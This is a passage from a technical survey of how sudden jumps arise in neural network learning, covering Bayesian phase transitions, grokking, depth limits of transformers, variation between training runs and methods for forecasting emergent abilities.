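Bayesian statistics gives the clearest version of such a switch. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the parameters. After $n$ training examples, the probability of a setting with average loss $L$ is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL}$. The probability of a solution is the sum of the probabilities of all the settings that amount to nearly the same solution, so it also depends on how many such settings exist.

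Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures how precisely a solution's parameters must be set with the learning coefficient, $\lambda$. Near a solution, the settings with a loss within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the solution's own loss fill a volume that shrinks roughly as $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ approaches zero. For the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, these settings form a disc with an area proportional to $\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $w_1^2$ and $w_2$ has no effect, the volume is proportional to $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In simple cases like these, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions in which a change raises the loss. A solution with a low $\lambda$ works without much precision, and in this sense it is simple.

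With $n$ examples, only settings within about $1/n$ of the lowest loss contribute much. A solution's total probability is therefore about $e^{-nL}n^{-\lambda}$, and minus the logarithm of this is

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n + c,$$

where $c$ is roughly constant and includes the effect of the learner's prior assumptions. The solution with the lowest $F$ is the most probable. The loss term grows in proportion to $n$ and the complexity term only as its logarithm, so a simple but less accurate solution can win when data are scarce and lose when they are plentiful.

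### Five corners or six

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) calculated such a switch for a network that compresses six features into two numbers and then reconstructs them. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. The network represents each feature by an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth feature. In the other, all six arrows point to the corners of a hexagon.

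The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and the hexagon 0.04819. The network has 18 parameters. Rotating the hexagon changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions that matter, so its learning coefficient is 8.5. In the pentagon, the three parameters of the ignored feature can also vary freely, so its coefficient is 7. Without the constants, the two solutions are equally probable when

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5 \ln n,$$

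which gives $n \approx 445$. The constants favour the pentagon by about 2.75, which moves the switch to 601 examples.

| Training examples | $F$ for the pentagon | $F$ for the hexagon | Hexagon's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 54.5 | 61.1 | 0.1% |
| 400 | 73.1 | 76.6 | 3% |
| 600 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 50% |
| 800 | 105.4 | 101.7 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 120.7 | 113.3 | 99.9% |

The formula is exact only for very large $n$, so its prediction could have failed at a few hundred examples. But when the researchers sampled from the actual probability distribution, the switch appeared between 600 and 700 examples.

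The hexagon's share rises steeply but continuously from 10% to 90% between about 480 and 720 examples. If the gaps in loss, complexity and constants were all ten times as large, the switch would be centered on the same number of examples but take about a tenth of the range. It would therefore approach a true phase transition as networks grew and their competing solutions differed in more parameters.

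### A switch that training may miss

Gradient descent follows a single path through the parameters and doesn't evaluate all the settings at once. Chen, Lau and colleagues never saw the switch from pentagon to hexagon during ordinary training. To make that switch, a network may have to pass through settings with a higher loss, which rarely happens under gradient descent.

They did see other sudden drops in the loss, for example from a solution with four corners to one with five. They had started these runs near a four-cornered solution to make such drops easier to observe. The estimated learning coefficient rose at each drop. They propose that every sudden transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition, although a Bayesian transition need not appear in training. Their analysis couldn't establish whether two of the transitions they observed have Bayesian counterparts.

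The Bayesian switch happens as the number of examples grows, whereas the drops during training happen as the number of steps grows while the data stay fixed.

### From word position to word meaning

An attention head can select words by their position, such as always the previous word, or by their meaning, such as the noun that a pronoun stands for. Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, found that the better choice changes at a specific amount of data. Their model is a single attention layer trained to imitate a rule that depends partly on position and partly on content. Each sentence it receives is a pair of random vectors in place of words.

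The control variable is the number of training sentences divided by the number of dimensions in each vector. When both numbers are very large, researchers can calculate the solution that minimizes the training objective. This solution uses position below a critical ratio and content above it. The position solution's weights have no overlap with the weights that define the content part of the rule, and the content solution has no overlap with position. Test error drops noticeably at the switch. The more the rule depends on position, the more data the layer needs before content becomes the better solution.

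The attention layer also needs to use meaning to outperform a simpler layer that can use only position. In the plotted example, the attention layer did worse below the critical ratio and overtook the simpler layer only when there was enough data to favour the solution based on meaning.

This is a phase transition in the strict sense, with the overlaps as order parameters. Simulations with up to 1,000 dimensions agreed well with the theory, and the agreement improved as the system grew. The theory describes which solution is best, but training may not find it. Cui and colleagues could reliably reach a solution only by starting gradient descent close to it. From random weights, training could end at either solution or get stuck at a third, so a real network might keep using position long after it had enough data to do better.

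### Grokking

In grokking, the competing solutions are memorising the training examples and learning the rule behind them. Power and colleagues first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers that generalised long after they had fitted their training data. Wang and colleagues found the same delay in transformers learning two-step inference. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) recounts that other researchers soon found grokking in ordinary feedforward networks too.

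In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the most complete account of what happens inside the network. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The main network soon got every training pair right but failed on the rest until around epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

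The researchers worked out the algorithm it had learned:

1. It places each number on a circle, at an angle of $w_k a$ for the number $a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.
2. It adds the two angles by multiplying and combining their sines and cosines, following the standard trigonometric identities for the sum of two angles. A full turn of the circle removes 113 from the sum automatically.
3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.
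4. It adds up the results for several values of $k$.

The last step is useful because a single wave barely separates the correct answer from the next-best answer, which scores 0.998. The network used five values of $k$, whose waves all peak together only at the correct answer. Removing these five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

Knowing the algorithm let them define two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, so it rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers. Together they divide training into three phases:

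| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network built most of the general algorithm while its test loss was flat. The test loss dropped only when training removed the memorised answers, which had presumably been distorting the output on new pairs. The removal was fairly quick even by internal measures. For example, the sum of the squared weights fell smoothly while the algorithm formed and sharply during the removal.

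### Why memorisation wins first

Both solutions fit the training pairs, so the training loss doesn't favour either one. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, determines which one the network uses. Nanda and colleagues found that networks took much longer to grok when the penalty was weaker and never grokked without some form of regularisation.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes how Varma and colleagues (2023) turned this into a theory of competition between two circuits. The memorising circuit forms faster, but the general circuit produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. Memorising each additional example requires larger weights, whereas the general circuit needs the same weights however many examples it covers. If the general circuit needs weights as large as those for memorising 1,000 examples, then 1,000 is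 the critical dataset size, above which the general circuit should prevail and below which memorisation should. Varma and colleagues predicted and confirmed that a network that has already grokked can go back to memorising if it trains further on too small a dataset, which they call ungrokking. They also predicted and confirmed that a network trained near the critical size may generalise late and only partly, which they call semi-grokking.

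A more complex solution replaced the pentagon, whereas a grokking network moves to a simpler one. The same comparison covers both cases because a memorising solution becomes more complex as the number of examples grows.

In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, the gap between training and test loss disappeared with enough data, but both losses still dropped sharply after some number of epochs. Competition with memorisation therefore explains why test loss falls later than training loss, but it doesn't fully explain why learning is sudden.

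### Hidden units that switch separately

In *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023) treat grokking as a discontinuous transition controlled by the amount of data, training noise or network width. They add noise to gradient descent and run it until the distribution of weights stops changing. The weights are then samples from a Bayesian distribution, so the theory describes where training ends up, not how long it takes.

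In one experiment, the target function had a linear and a cubic part, both of which depended on the same single direction in a 150-dimensional input. The order parameter was the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and that direction. Before the transition, the overlap was close to zero for every unit. At the transition, values near 1 and −1 became about as probable as values near zero, with almost none in between.

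Each unit that switches reduces the remaining error, which weakens the pull on the others to switch, so over some range switched and unswitched units coexist. Rubin and colleagues compare this to compressing water vapour, where droplets form while the rest stays vapour. Beyond that range, every unit has switched.

The network's output adds up the contributions of many units, so it can change gradually even though each unit jumps. In the experiment, the amount of the cubic part that the network learned stayed near zero and then began to grow. The bend where growth began became sharper as the researchers enlarged the network, input and dataset together, as a phase transition in the strict sense requires. The switch also reduced the amount of data needed. The network began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, while the researchers estimate that a very wide network that doesn't adapt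 its features would need about 500,000.

The theory explains a sudden change in what the units represent, but not the long delay between fitting the training data and generalising, which is central to grokking. To make the calculation possible, Rubin and colleagues replace sums over the training examples with averages over all possible inputs, which removes the difference between training and test error. Their simulations with finite datasets show both that difference and the same change in the units.

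### Models that see most text only once

Nanda and colleagues' transformer went through its training set about 10,000 times before it generalised, whereas developers often train large language models on most of their text only once. With a single pass, memorising earlier text helps little because the next batch is new. The training loss also measures performance on unseen text, so a long period of perfect training scores and poor test scores can't occur in the same form.

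*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that grokking may become more relevant as developers run out of high-quality text and train for longer on what they have. This is a reason to look for grokking in language models, but it doesn't show that it happens. The objection that models rarely see the same data repeatedly is weaker for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which often reuse a small set of problems many times, but reuse alone doesn't produce grokking.

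*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025) reports a similar delay in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that trained on its text roughly once. The researchers took ten evenly spaced checkpoints and found when the loss on each sampled training text became low and stayed there. They then briefly trained each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. Benchmark scores began to rise steadily only after the loss on many texts had settled, and mathematics and code required more such texts than the other two areas. When they matched groups of training texts with similar test questions, accuracy on the questions jumped well after the loss on the texts had levelled off.

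The evidence for a jump is weaker than it appears in the plots. Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by the checkpoint from which the model always answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group had to reach 100% by that checkpoint. They also focused on the training texts whose loss stabilised earliest, which makes a long delay more likely. They compared loss on these texts with a pass-or-fail score on the questions, and such a score can lag behind gradual improvement for the reasons Schaeffer and colleagues gave. A low loss also does not show that the model has memorised a text, since it may predict the text accurately before training on it.

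Their internal measurements are more informative. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had settled, the routes of different texts through the experts kept growing more alike. So the model was still reorganising how it processed text it already predicted well. This resembles the hidden phase of grokking, although no one has shown that the shared routes cause the later improvement on benchmarks.

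### Complexity and behaviour over a whole training run

The learning coefficient should change when one solution replaces another, even if researchers don't know what either solution is. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimated it throughout the training of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for matching changes in the model.

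| Stage | Training steps | What changed in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | It learned to predict from the current token alone |
| 2 | 900–6,500 | It began to use word order and learned common phrases |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token developed |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed and in-context learning improved |
| 5 | After 17,000 | The researchers found nothing significant |

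Complexity and behaviour matched in most stages, but not in stages 3 and 5. In stage 5, the complexity curve indicated a separate stage with no visible change in the model. In stage 3, measured complexity fell while the model was building part of the induction circuit. The usual theories of stepwise learning predict that complexity rises with each step, and Hoogland and colleagues have no full explanation for the decrease.

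The third mismatch appeared in a second transformer, which learned to continue numerical patterns from examples in its prompt. Late in training, its measured complexity fell for a long time while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving. Its predictions on unusually large inputs got worse, which an ordinary test would not have shown. Many of the weights that rescale its internal signals had shrunk to zero, so the model used fewer internal dimensions.

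The matches between stages and changes in the model are correlations, and a researcher who checks enough of its properties will probably find one that changes in any given stage. Similar stages did appear in repeated runs. The learning coefficient is defined at a minimum of the loss, which a model in the middle of training generally hasn't reached. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual.

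### Whether the later solution exists before the switch

In Nanda and colleagues' account, the later solution grows inside the network for thousands of epochs before the test score moves. Restricted loss can reveal this growth, but the researchers could define that measure only after they had found the five frequencies in the finished network. They also could not calculate in advance when the test score would move. Hoogland and colleagues found a similar early sign. The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to exchange information during stage 2, before the model's outputs or attention patterns showed the circuit.

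In the Bayesian theory, the hexagon is always a possible solution, but each network holds either a pentagon or a hexagon. The theory therefore doesn't imply that a hexagon is growing inside a pentagon network. The precursor to the switch is the share of sampled networks that hold a hexagon, which is about 3% at 400 examples and 14% at 500. A researcher could detect this by sampling a hundred networks, but not by examining a single pentagon network. Ordinary training runs may not show these shares, since gradient descent can miss the switch.

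In Cui and colleagues' model, the solution based on meaning can exist below the critical amount of data, but the solution based on position contains no trace of it. Starting training near the solution based on meaning would reveal it, but this requires knowing that solution in advance.

Rubin and colleagues' theory predicts that specialised units are absent or extremely rare before the transition, and that larger systems show fewer early signs of it. The probability that a unit has switched early falls exponentially with the size of the input. If that probability is $e^{-0.05d}$ for an input with $d$ dimensions, about one unit in 1,800 has switched when $d = 150$, and about one in ten trillion when $d = 600$. Rubin and colleagues suggest watching for outliers among the units, which should work best in small networks or once the mixed phase has begun.

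The Bayesian formula can forecast the amount of data at which a switch will occur if the losses and learning coefficients of both solutions are known. Small errors in these values can change the forecast considerably. If the gap in learning coefficients between pentagon and hexagon were 2 instead of 1.5, the predicted switch would move from 601 to about 780 examples. A developer who has never seen the later solution can't measure its loss or learning coefficient, and so can't make the forecast.

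## Whether jumps in training become jumps in model size

Induction heads, grokking and the drops at the end of loss plateaus all arise during the training of a single model. The debate about emergent abilities, however, began with a comparison of finished models in which only the larger ones could do a task. A jump during training doesn't imply a jump between model sizes. For example, Olsson and colleagues' full-scale models all formed induction heads after a few billion tokens, so a plot of the finished models against size would show no jump.

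Sudden changes during training are easy to confuse with sudden changes as models grow. The Shakespeare study, *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, argues that transitions visible in raw training steps strengthen the case that emergence is intrinsic to neural training. But it tested only one size of model, so its results cannot show what changes with size.

### A fixed training length can create a size threshold

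A jump in training does become a jump in size if larger models make it sooner and every model stops at the same step. Suppose that an ability appears at step

$$t(N) = cN^{-\beta}$$

in a model with $N$ parameters, where $c$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. After $T$ steps, only models with at least $(c/T)^{1/\beta}$ parameters have the ability. With $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, a model four times as large needs half as many steps:

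| Parameters | Step at which the ability appears | Present after 100,000 steps | Present after 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 400,000 | No | No |
| 40 million | 200,000 | No | Yes |
| 160 million | 100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 640 million | 50,000 | Yes | Yes |

Doubling the training length lowers the threshold from 160 million parameters to 40 million. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and the training run, and smaller models may be able to learn the task with more training.

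A jump that is sudden in every training run can also look gradual across model sizes if size has only a small effect on the speed of learning (small $\beta$). Suppose that the score rises from 10% to 90% while the number of steps grows by half. Across models that all stop at the same step, the same rise requires increasing model size by a factor of $1.5^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.25 if $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ but about 58 if $\beta = 0.1$.

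A jump during training can look like a jump in model size when developers train larger models on more data. If induction heads form after 3 billion tokens in every model, and each model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, models with fewer than 150 million parameters will lack them. A plot against model size would show a threshold even though size had no effect on the number of tokens needed.

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, give an example in which the threshold is in the amount of training data. They trained the smallest GPT-2 architecture on invented facts and on questions that link several of them, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. After 20,000 training steps, it scored 4.9% on three-link questions when trained on 100,000 of them and 94.6% when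 trained on 200,000. In the runs they plotted, however, the model trained on 200,000 questions was still at 10% at step 5,000, while one trained on 400,000 had reached 100%. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have put the threshold between 200,000 and 400,000 questions instead of between 100,000 and 200,000.

There is less direct evidence for model size, although Wang and colleagues' larger models learned two-step inference in fewer training steps. Longer training can't keep lowering the size threshold if a small network lacks the capacity for the skill, as in the quantization model.

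### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

The formula assumes that all models of one size learn the ability at the same step. In practice, two runs with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data, can end with very different abilities. In a December 2024 workshop paper, *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Saphra and Kakade proposed that this variation explains many apparent breakthroughs. The expanded version is *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025).

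Suppose a researcher trains ten models of one size and their average accuracy is 0.3. All ten might score about 0.3, or three might score 1 and seven score 0. In the second case, if six of ten models score 1 at the next size and the rest score 0, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the median jumps from 0 to 1.

Most developers train one model per size, which makes a jump likely even if the chance that a run learns the ability rises steadily with size. Suppose this chance is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five successive sizes. A series with one run at each size then has a 57% chance of showing a single switch from failure to success, which could fall between any two adjacent sizes. In most other cases, the ability appears at one size and is missing at a larger one.

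The researchers looked for such clusters in four tasks:

| Task | Models | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one number to another, over sequences longer than in training | 1 to 8 layers, or widths of 64 to 1,024 | 250 | Every one-layer model failed, and about 75% of two-layer models succeeded |
| Addition of numbers longer than in training | 1 to 12 layers, or widths of 64 to 768 | 200 | Two clusters, with some failures even at the largest sizes |
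| Turning English statements into questions | 3 to 6 layers | 80 | With three layers, one cluster near 70%; with six, most runs at 100% and some at 0% |
| MMLU exam questions | Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and its last layer reset | 80 | Several clusters when MMLU made up 10% of the training data |

The clusters also appeared in the task loss, so scoring rules don't explain them. On MMLU, some clusters among weak models showed up in the loss but not in accuracy. The ordinary training loss had only one cluster, so two runs could have nearly the same training loss but differ greatly on the task.

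The question task shows what the failed runs had learned. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a model has to move the main auxiliary verb, "does". A model that moves the first auxiliary instead writes "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?". The question examples in training fitted both rules. Runs that scored 0% on the test had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently, so training them longer might not help. The three-layer models applied neither rule consistently, which is why adding layers split one cluster into two.

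The oddest result was on counting, where average accuracy fell and then rose again as the researchers widened four-layer models. Among the runs that scored at least 50%, average accuracy improved steadily with width, so the dip came from a change in how many runs reached that score.

These results support the claim that a smooth change in the odds can produce a sharp jump in a typical run. Thresholds can still exist, because the two clusters can appear suddenly once a network has the minimum capacity for the task, as they did when counting models went from one layer to two. We are also uncertain how much large models vary in this way. The MMLU runs varied only after starting from the same pretrained model, and repeating the full training of a large model hundreds of times would be extremely expensive.

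### Too few layers to follow a chain

One-layer models failed at counting at every width and seed. If an architecture can't represent a solution, longer training doesn't help. For transformers, the clearest limits of this kind come from depth, because information can go through only one stage per layer in a forward pass.

In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) asked how many layers a model needs to follow a chain of $k$ links in one pass. Each link is the lookup that an induction head performs. In the sequence b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last letter is "a", and the letter after the previous "a" is "b". Repeating the lookup from that "b" gives "c", the answer for two links.

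Following $k$ links might seem to require $k$ layers, but a transformer can do better because all positions work at once:

1. The first two layers find the result of one link from every position.
2. In the next layer, each position looks up the place its link leads to and copies the result stored there, so it now holds the result of two links.
3. Each further layer repeats this, giving four links, then eight, then sixteen.

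Sanford and colleagues proved that a transformer with one head per layer can do this in

$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers. They then trained models with 500,000 to 5 million parameters. Four-layer models did well on chains of up to about 4 links, five-layer models on up to 8, and six-layer models on up to 16, the longest tested. On a test made only of 16-link chains, adding the sixth layer would look like a breakthrough. On a test with equal numbers of chains of every length from 1 to 16, the same models would score about 25%, 50% and 100%.

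*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) finds similar numbers in a simplified model of how information moves between tokens. With five layers, the model can always follow chains of up to 15 steps but never chains of more than 40.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, extended the result to two other problems. One is recognising regular languages, which amounts to tracking which of a fixed set of states a system is in after a series of changes, such as whether a switch ends up on or off. The other is deciding whether two points in a network are connected. They proved that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for both. Their construction guarantees that 32 layers can handle strings of 107 symbols and networks of 128 points, and that 80 layers can handle strings of 440,000 symbols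 and networks of 2.1 billion points. Depth would therefore rarely limit a large model on these problems.

### Which limits are proven

A single working design proves that a given number of layers is enough, but proving that the task can't be done with fewer requires ruling out every shallower design. Most such impossibility proofs depend on unproven conjectures.

Sanford and colleagues assume that parallel machines, each with limited memory, can't quickly tell one ring of $N$ points from two rings half that size. Other results assume that two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, differ. TC⁰ contains problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve using majority-vote gates, and a transformer with a fixed number of layers is roughly such a circuit. NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most researchers believe NC¹ is larger, but no one has proved it. Under this assumption,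 *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) shows that a fixed-depth transformer can't always find the end of a chain unless it writes out steps.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) gave the first unconditional limit for transformers with several layers. In its task, the prompt contains $L$ functions to apply in sequence, and each step after the first also needs part of a query at the end of the prompt. Earlier tokens can't attend to the query, so they can't combine steps in advance. With $L+1$ layers, a very small transformer can do the task. With $L$ layers, the product of the number of heads, head dimension and bits of precision has to exceed $n^{2^{-4L}}$, where $n$ is the prompt length. The gap in size is exponential for very long prompts, but the bound is tiny at practical lengths. For two layers and a million tokens,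 the product only has to exceed about 1.06.

Yao and colleagues' limit is also unconditional, but it assumes that where the model attends doesn't depend on the entity in the question. Under that assumption, for some sets of facts, a model with $H$ heads, $d$ hidden units and $p$ bits of precision needs at least $k/(8pdH)$ layers to recall $k$ stored facts in sequence. With the dimensions of their GPT-2 and 16-bit numbers, that is one layer per 1.2 million facts. The bound shows that depth must eventually grow with $k$, but it can't explain why a model fails to recall four facts in sequence.

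The model was deep enough to answer four-link questions, but its accuracy on them was only 6.3% with a million training questions, compared with 100% with 2 million. When the researchers taught it shorter chains first, 100,000 four-link questions were enough.

Extra width can also replace depth when the facts are stored in the model. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives constructions in which one layer can follow any number of links if its internal representations or its feedforward part are large enough. The size of the representations grows exponentially with the number of links. One layer needs far less width if the model writes out the intermediate steps.

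### What writing out the steps changes

Each token the model writes becomes input for its next pass, so a long answer gives the model many passes in sequence. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, tested the effect of this on a problem equivalent to tracking an object with 60 possible orientations through a list of rotations. A four-layer transformer that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got every list right, up to the longest tested, which had 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced these notes with filler, it did no better than guessing, which is right 1.7% of the time.

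Without written steps, models tracked about the first 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, however long the list was. During training, the researchers gave these models the correct orientation at every position, so a lack of feedback doesn't explain the failure. According to the theory behind this task, a model with any fixed number of layers eventually does no better than guessing. At the numerical precision assumed in the main theorems, that claim also depends on TC⁰ and NC¹ being different.

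The notes have to be long enough. Models that recorded only some of the orientations did no better than guessing. Sanford and colleagues similarly proved, without assuming any conjecture, that a one-layer transformer needs at least $k$ written tokens to follow $k$ links unless it is very large. A developer can therefore produce a jump on long chains without changing model size, by training the model to write out enough steps.

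It is less clear how close large models come to their depth limits. He and colleagues gave the rotation problem in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, none scored above 3%, even on four rotations, although a trained four-layer model could track 30. The large models evidently hadn't learned a solution that their depth allowed. Earlier studies had found no sign that pretrained models use later layers to combine intermediate results. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), which tested chains of family relationships, found evidence that partly contradicts their findings.

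### Why a good sigmoid fit is not enough

*Phase-Transitional Scaling*, listed at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, makes a more general claim about jumps. It treats emergent abilities as phase transitions and describes each with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve of the form

$$A(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma(x-x_0)}},$$

where $x$ is the control variable, $x_0$ the threshold and $\gamma$ the sharpness. In tests on 12 capabilities, the sigmoid won 47 of 48 comparisons and predicted new results four times as accurately as power laws did. Curves from different architectures also collapsed onto one another, with the common curve explaining 94% of the variance.

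These results support the sigmoid as a description, but many processes without a phase transition produce the same shape. A score that starts near 0 and ends near 1 has to flatten at both ends, which an ordinary power law can't do. In Saxe and colleagues' model, the product of two weights follows a sigmoid exactly. An average over successful and failed runs can follow one too.

Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another way to get a flat stretch followed by a rise. As models grew, performance on hard questions first worsened and then improved, while performance on easy questions improved, worsened and improved again. Suppose five successively larger models score 40, 50, 45, 60 and 80% on easy questions and 30, 20, 25, 40 and 60% on hard ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, they average 35, 35, 35, 50 and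 70%. Wu and Lo also point out that sigmoid fits usually include models already past the threshold, so they don't predict emergence.

The collapse across architectures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because shifting any sigmoid by its own threshold and stretching it by its own sharpness gives the same curve. The three theories that the paper connects to the sigmoid also make different predictions. In a large random graph, for example, the share of nodes in the largest connected cluster stays at zero until the percolation threshold and then bends upwards, which isn't a sigmoid.

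A finite-size test would check whether $\gamma$ grows without limit as the system grows. The researcher needs a measure of system size that is separate from the control variable, such as the number of skills when the control variable is links per skill. The researcher then measures the order parameter at several system sizes and finds the width of each rise from 10% to 90%, which is $4.4/\gamma$. A width that keeps shrinking towards zero, as in a majority vote, is evidence of a phase transition, while one that levels off above zero means the curve is only steep.

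The curves for all system sizes should then collapse using one critical point and one set of exponents. For a discontinuous transition, repeated runs near the threshold should also form two clusters, with fewer runs between them as the system grows. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports suggestive clusters, but it used model size as the control variable and had no separate system size to increase.

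### Rare successes and shorter chains

If a jump across sizes comes from a fixed training length, smaller models should acquire the ability when they train longer. If it comes from random variation between runs, a few small models should succeed. At a size where 10% of runs succeed, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If only 1% succeed, this takes 299 runs, which is practical for a tiny transformer but not for a large language model. Below the minimum capacity, no run can succeed, as with the one-layer counting models, which were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but always failed on longer ones.

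A depth limit should instead produce success on short chains and failure on long ones in every run. The longest chain each model can follow can then be used to forecast the limit for deeper models, but the forecast depends on how that length grows with depth. In Sanford and colleagues' experiment, it doubled with each added layer. The figures of 8, 30 and 110 rotations from He and colleagues grow roughly with the square of the number of layers, which would give about 400 rotations for 16 layers. If the length instead doubled with each layer after 110, the forecast would be about 28,000. Testing only 64-rotation lists would not support either forecast, because the two-layer and four-layer models both fail on them.

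## Looking for precursors in small models

Each explanation of a sudden jump predicts something different about models that haven't jumped yet.

| Mechanism | What a small or half-trained model should show | What it should lack | What would count against the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying subskills | Rising subskill scores, and rare successes on the whole task at about the rate of their product | Reliable subskills | A jump on the whole task while the subskill scores stay level |
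| Missing combination step | Reliable subskills | Whole-task success anywhere near the product | Whole-task scores that match the product at every size |
| Learning skills by elimination | A minority of the skills, growing faster near the jump | Skills that appear only beside other unlearned skills | Early mastery of skills that never appear without other unlearned ones |
| Percolation of a skill graph | Success on closely linked skills, in clusters that grow | Success on most random pairs | Equal success on pairs with and without a path between them |
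| Loss plateau | An internal signal that grows with training | A visible fall in the loss | No growth in that signal until the loss drops |
| Circuit with dependent parts | A partial solution | The complete circuit | An equally sudden jump when only one part is left to learn |
| Grokking | A general solution growing beneath memorised answers | Good scores on new problems | No general solution until the test score moves |
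| Bayesian switch | The later solution in a small share of sampled networks | Any trace of it in the rest | A share that doesn't change with the amount of data |
| Variation between runs | A few runs that succeed | Success in a typical run | The same middling score in every run |
| Too little capacity | The more common skills | Any sign of the rarer skill | The skill appearing after longer training at the same size |
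| Too little depth | Success on short chains | Success on long chains in any run | A shallow model that reliably follows long chains without writing out steps |

Several of these can be true of the same task. For example, a circuit can form at the end of a plateau and supply the missing combination step.

### Thousands of attempts at one question

If a task needs ten independent subskills and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it completes the task about 6 times in a million. A benchmark of 100 such questions will almost certainly record no successes. An evaluator would need about 170,000 attempts to expect one success, and about 510,000 for a 95% chance of at least one.

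Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, used this kind of repeated sampling to forecast a larger model's scores. In their method, PassUntil, a model answers the same question repeatedly until it has been right $r$ times, where $r$ is usually 1 or 2. If this takes $K$ attempts, the estimated success rate is $r/K$. They stop at about 100,000 attempts if the model keeps failing. Calculating the rate from token probabilities would take less compute, but a question can have several correct answers, and a model can often write the same answer with different tokens.

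They assumed that the success rate follows Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, $P = \exp(-cN^{-\alpha})$, which makes $\ln(-\ln P)$ a straight line when plotted against $\ln N$. They then trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They fitted the formula to the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to forecast the success rate of the largest.

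Easy questions approach 100% while hard ones still look impossible, so the more accurate version of the method fits a separate curve to each question. For questions that the small models almost never got right, it also uses their loss on the correct answer. The forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter models were:

| Task | Training text | Forecast | Measured | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
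| HumanEval (writing short programs) | Code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.40% | 4.28% | 3% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.352% | 0.346% | 2% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emoji) | Code and general text | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's abstract gives only the best of the four figures, 0.05%. The extrapolation was also short, since the largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much compute. Still, performance on Emoji Movie, which researchers often cite as an emergent ability, improved measurably in models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test.

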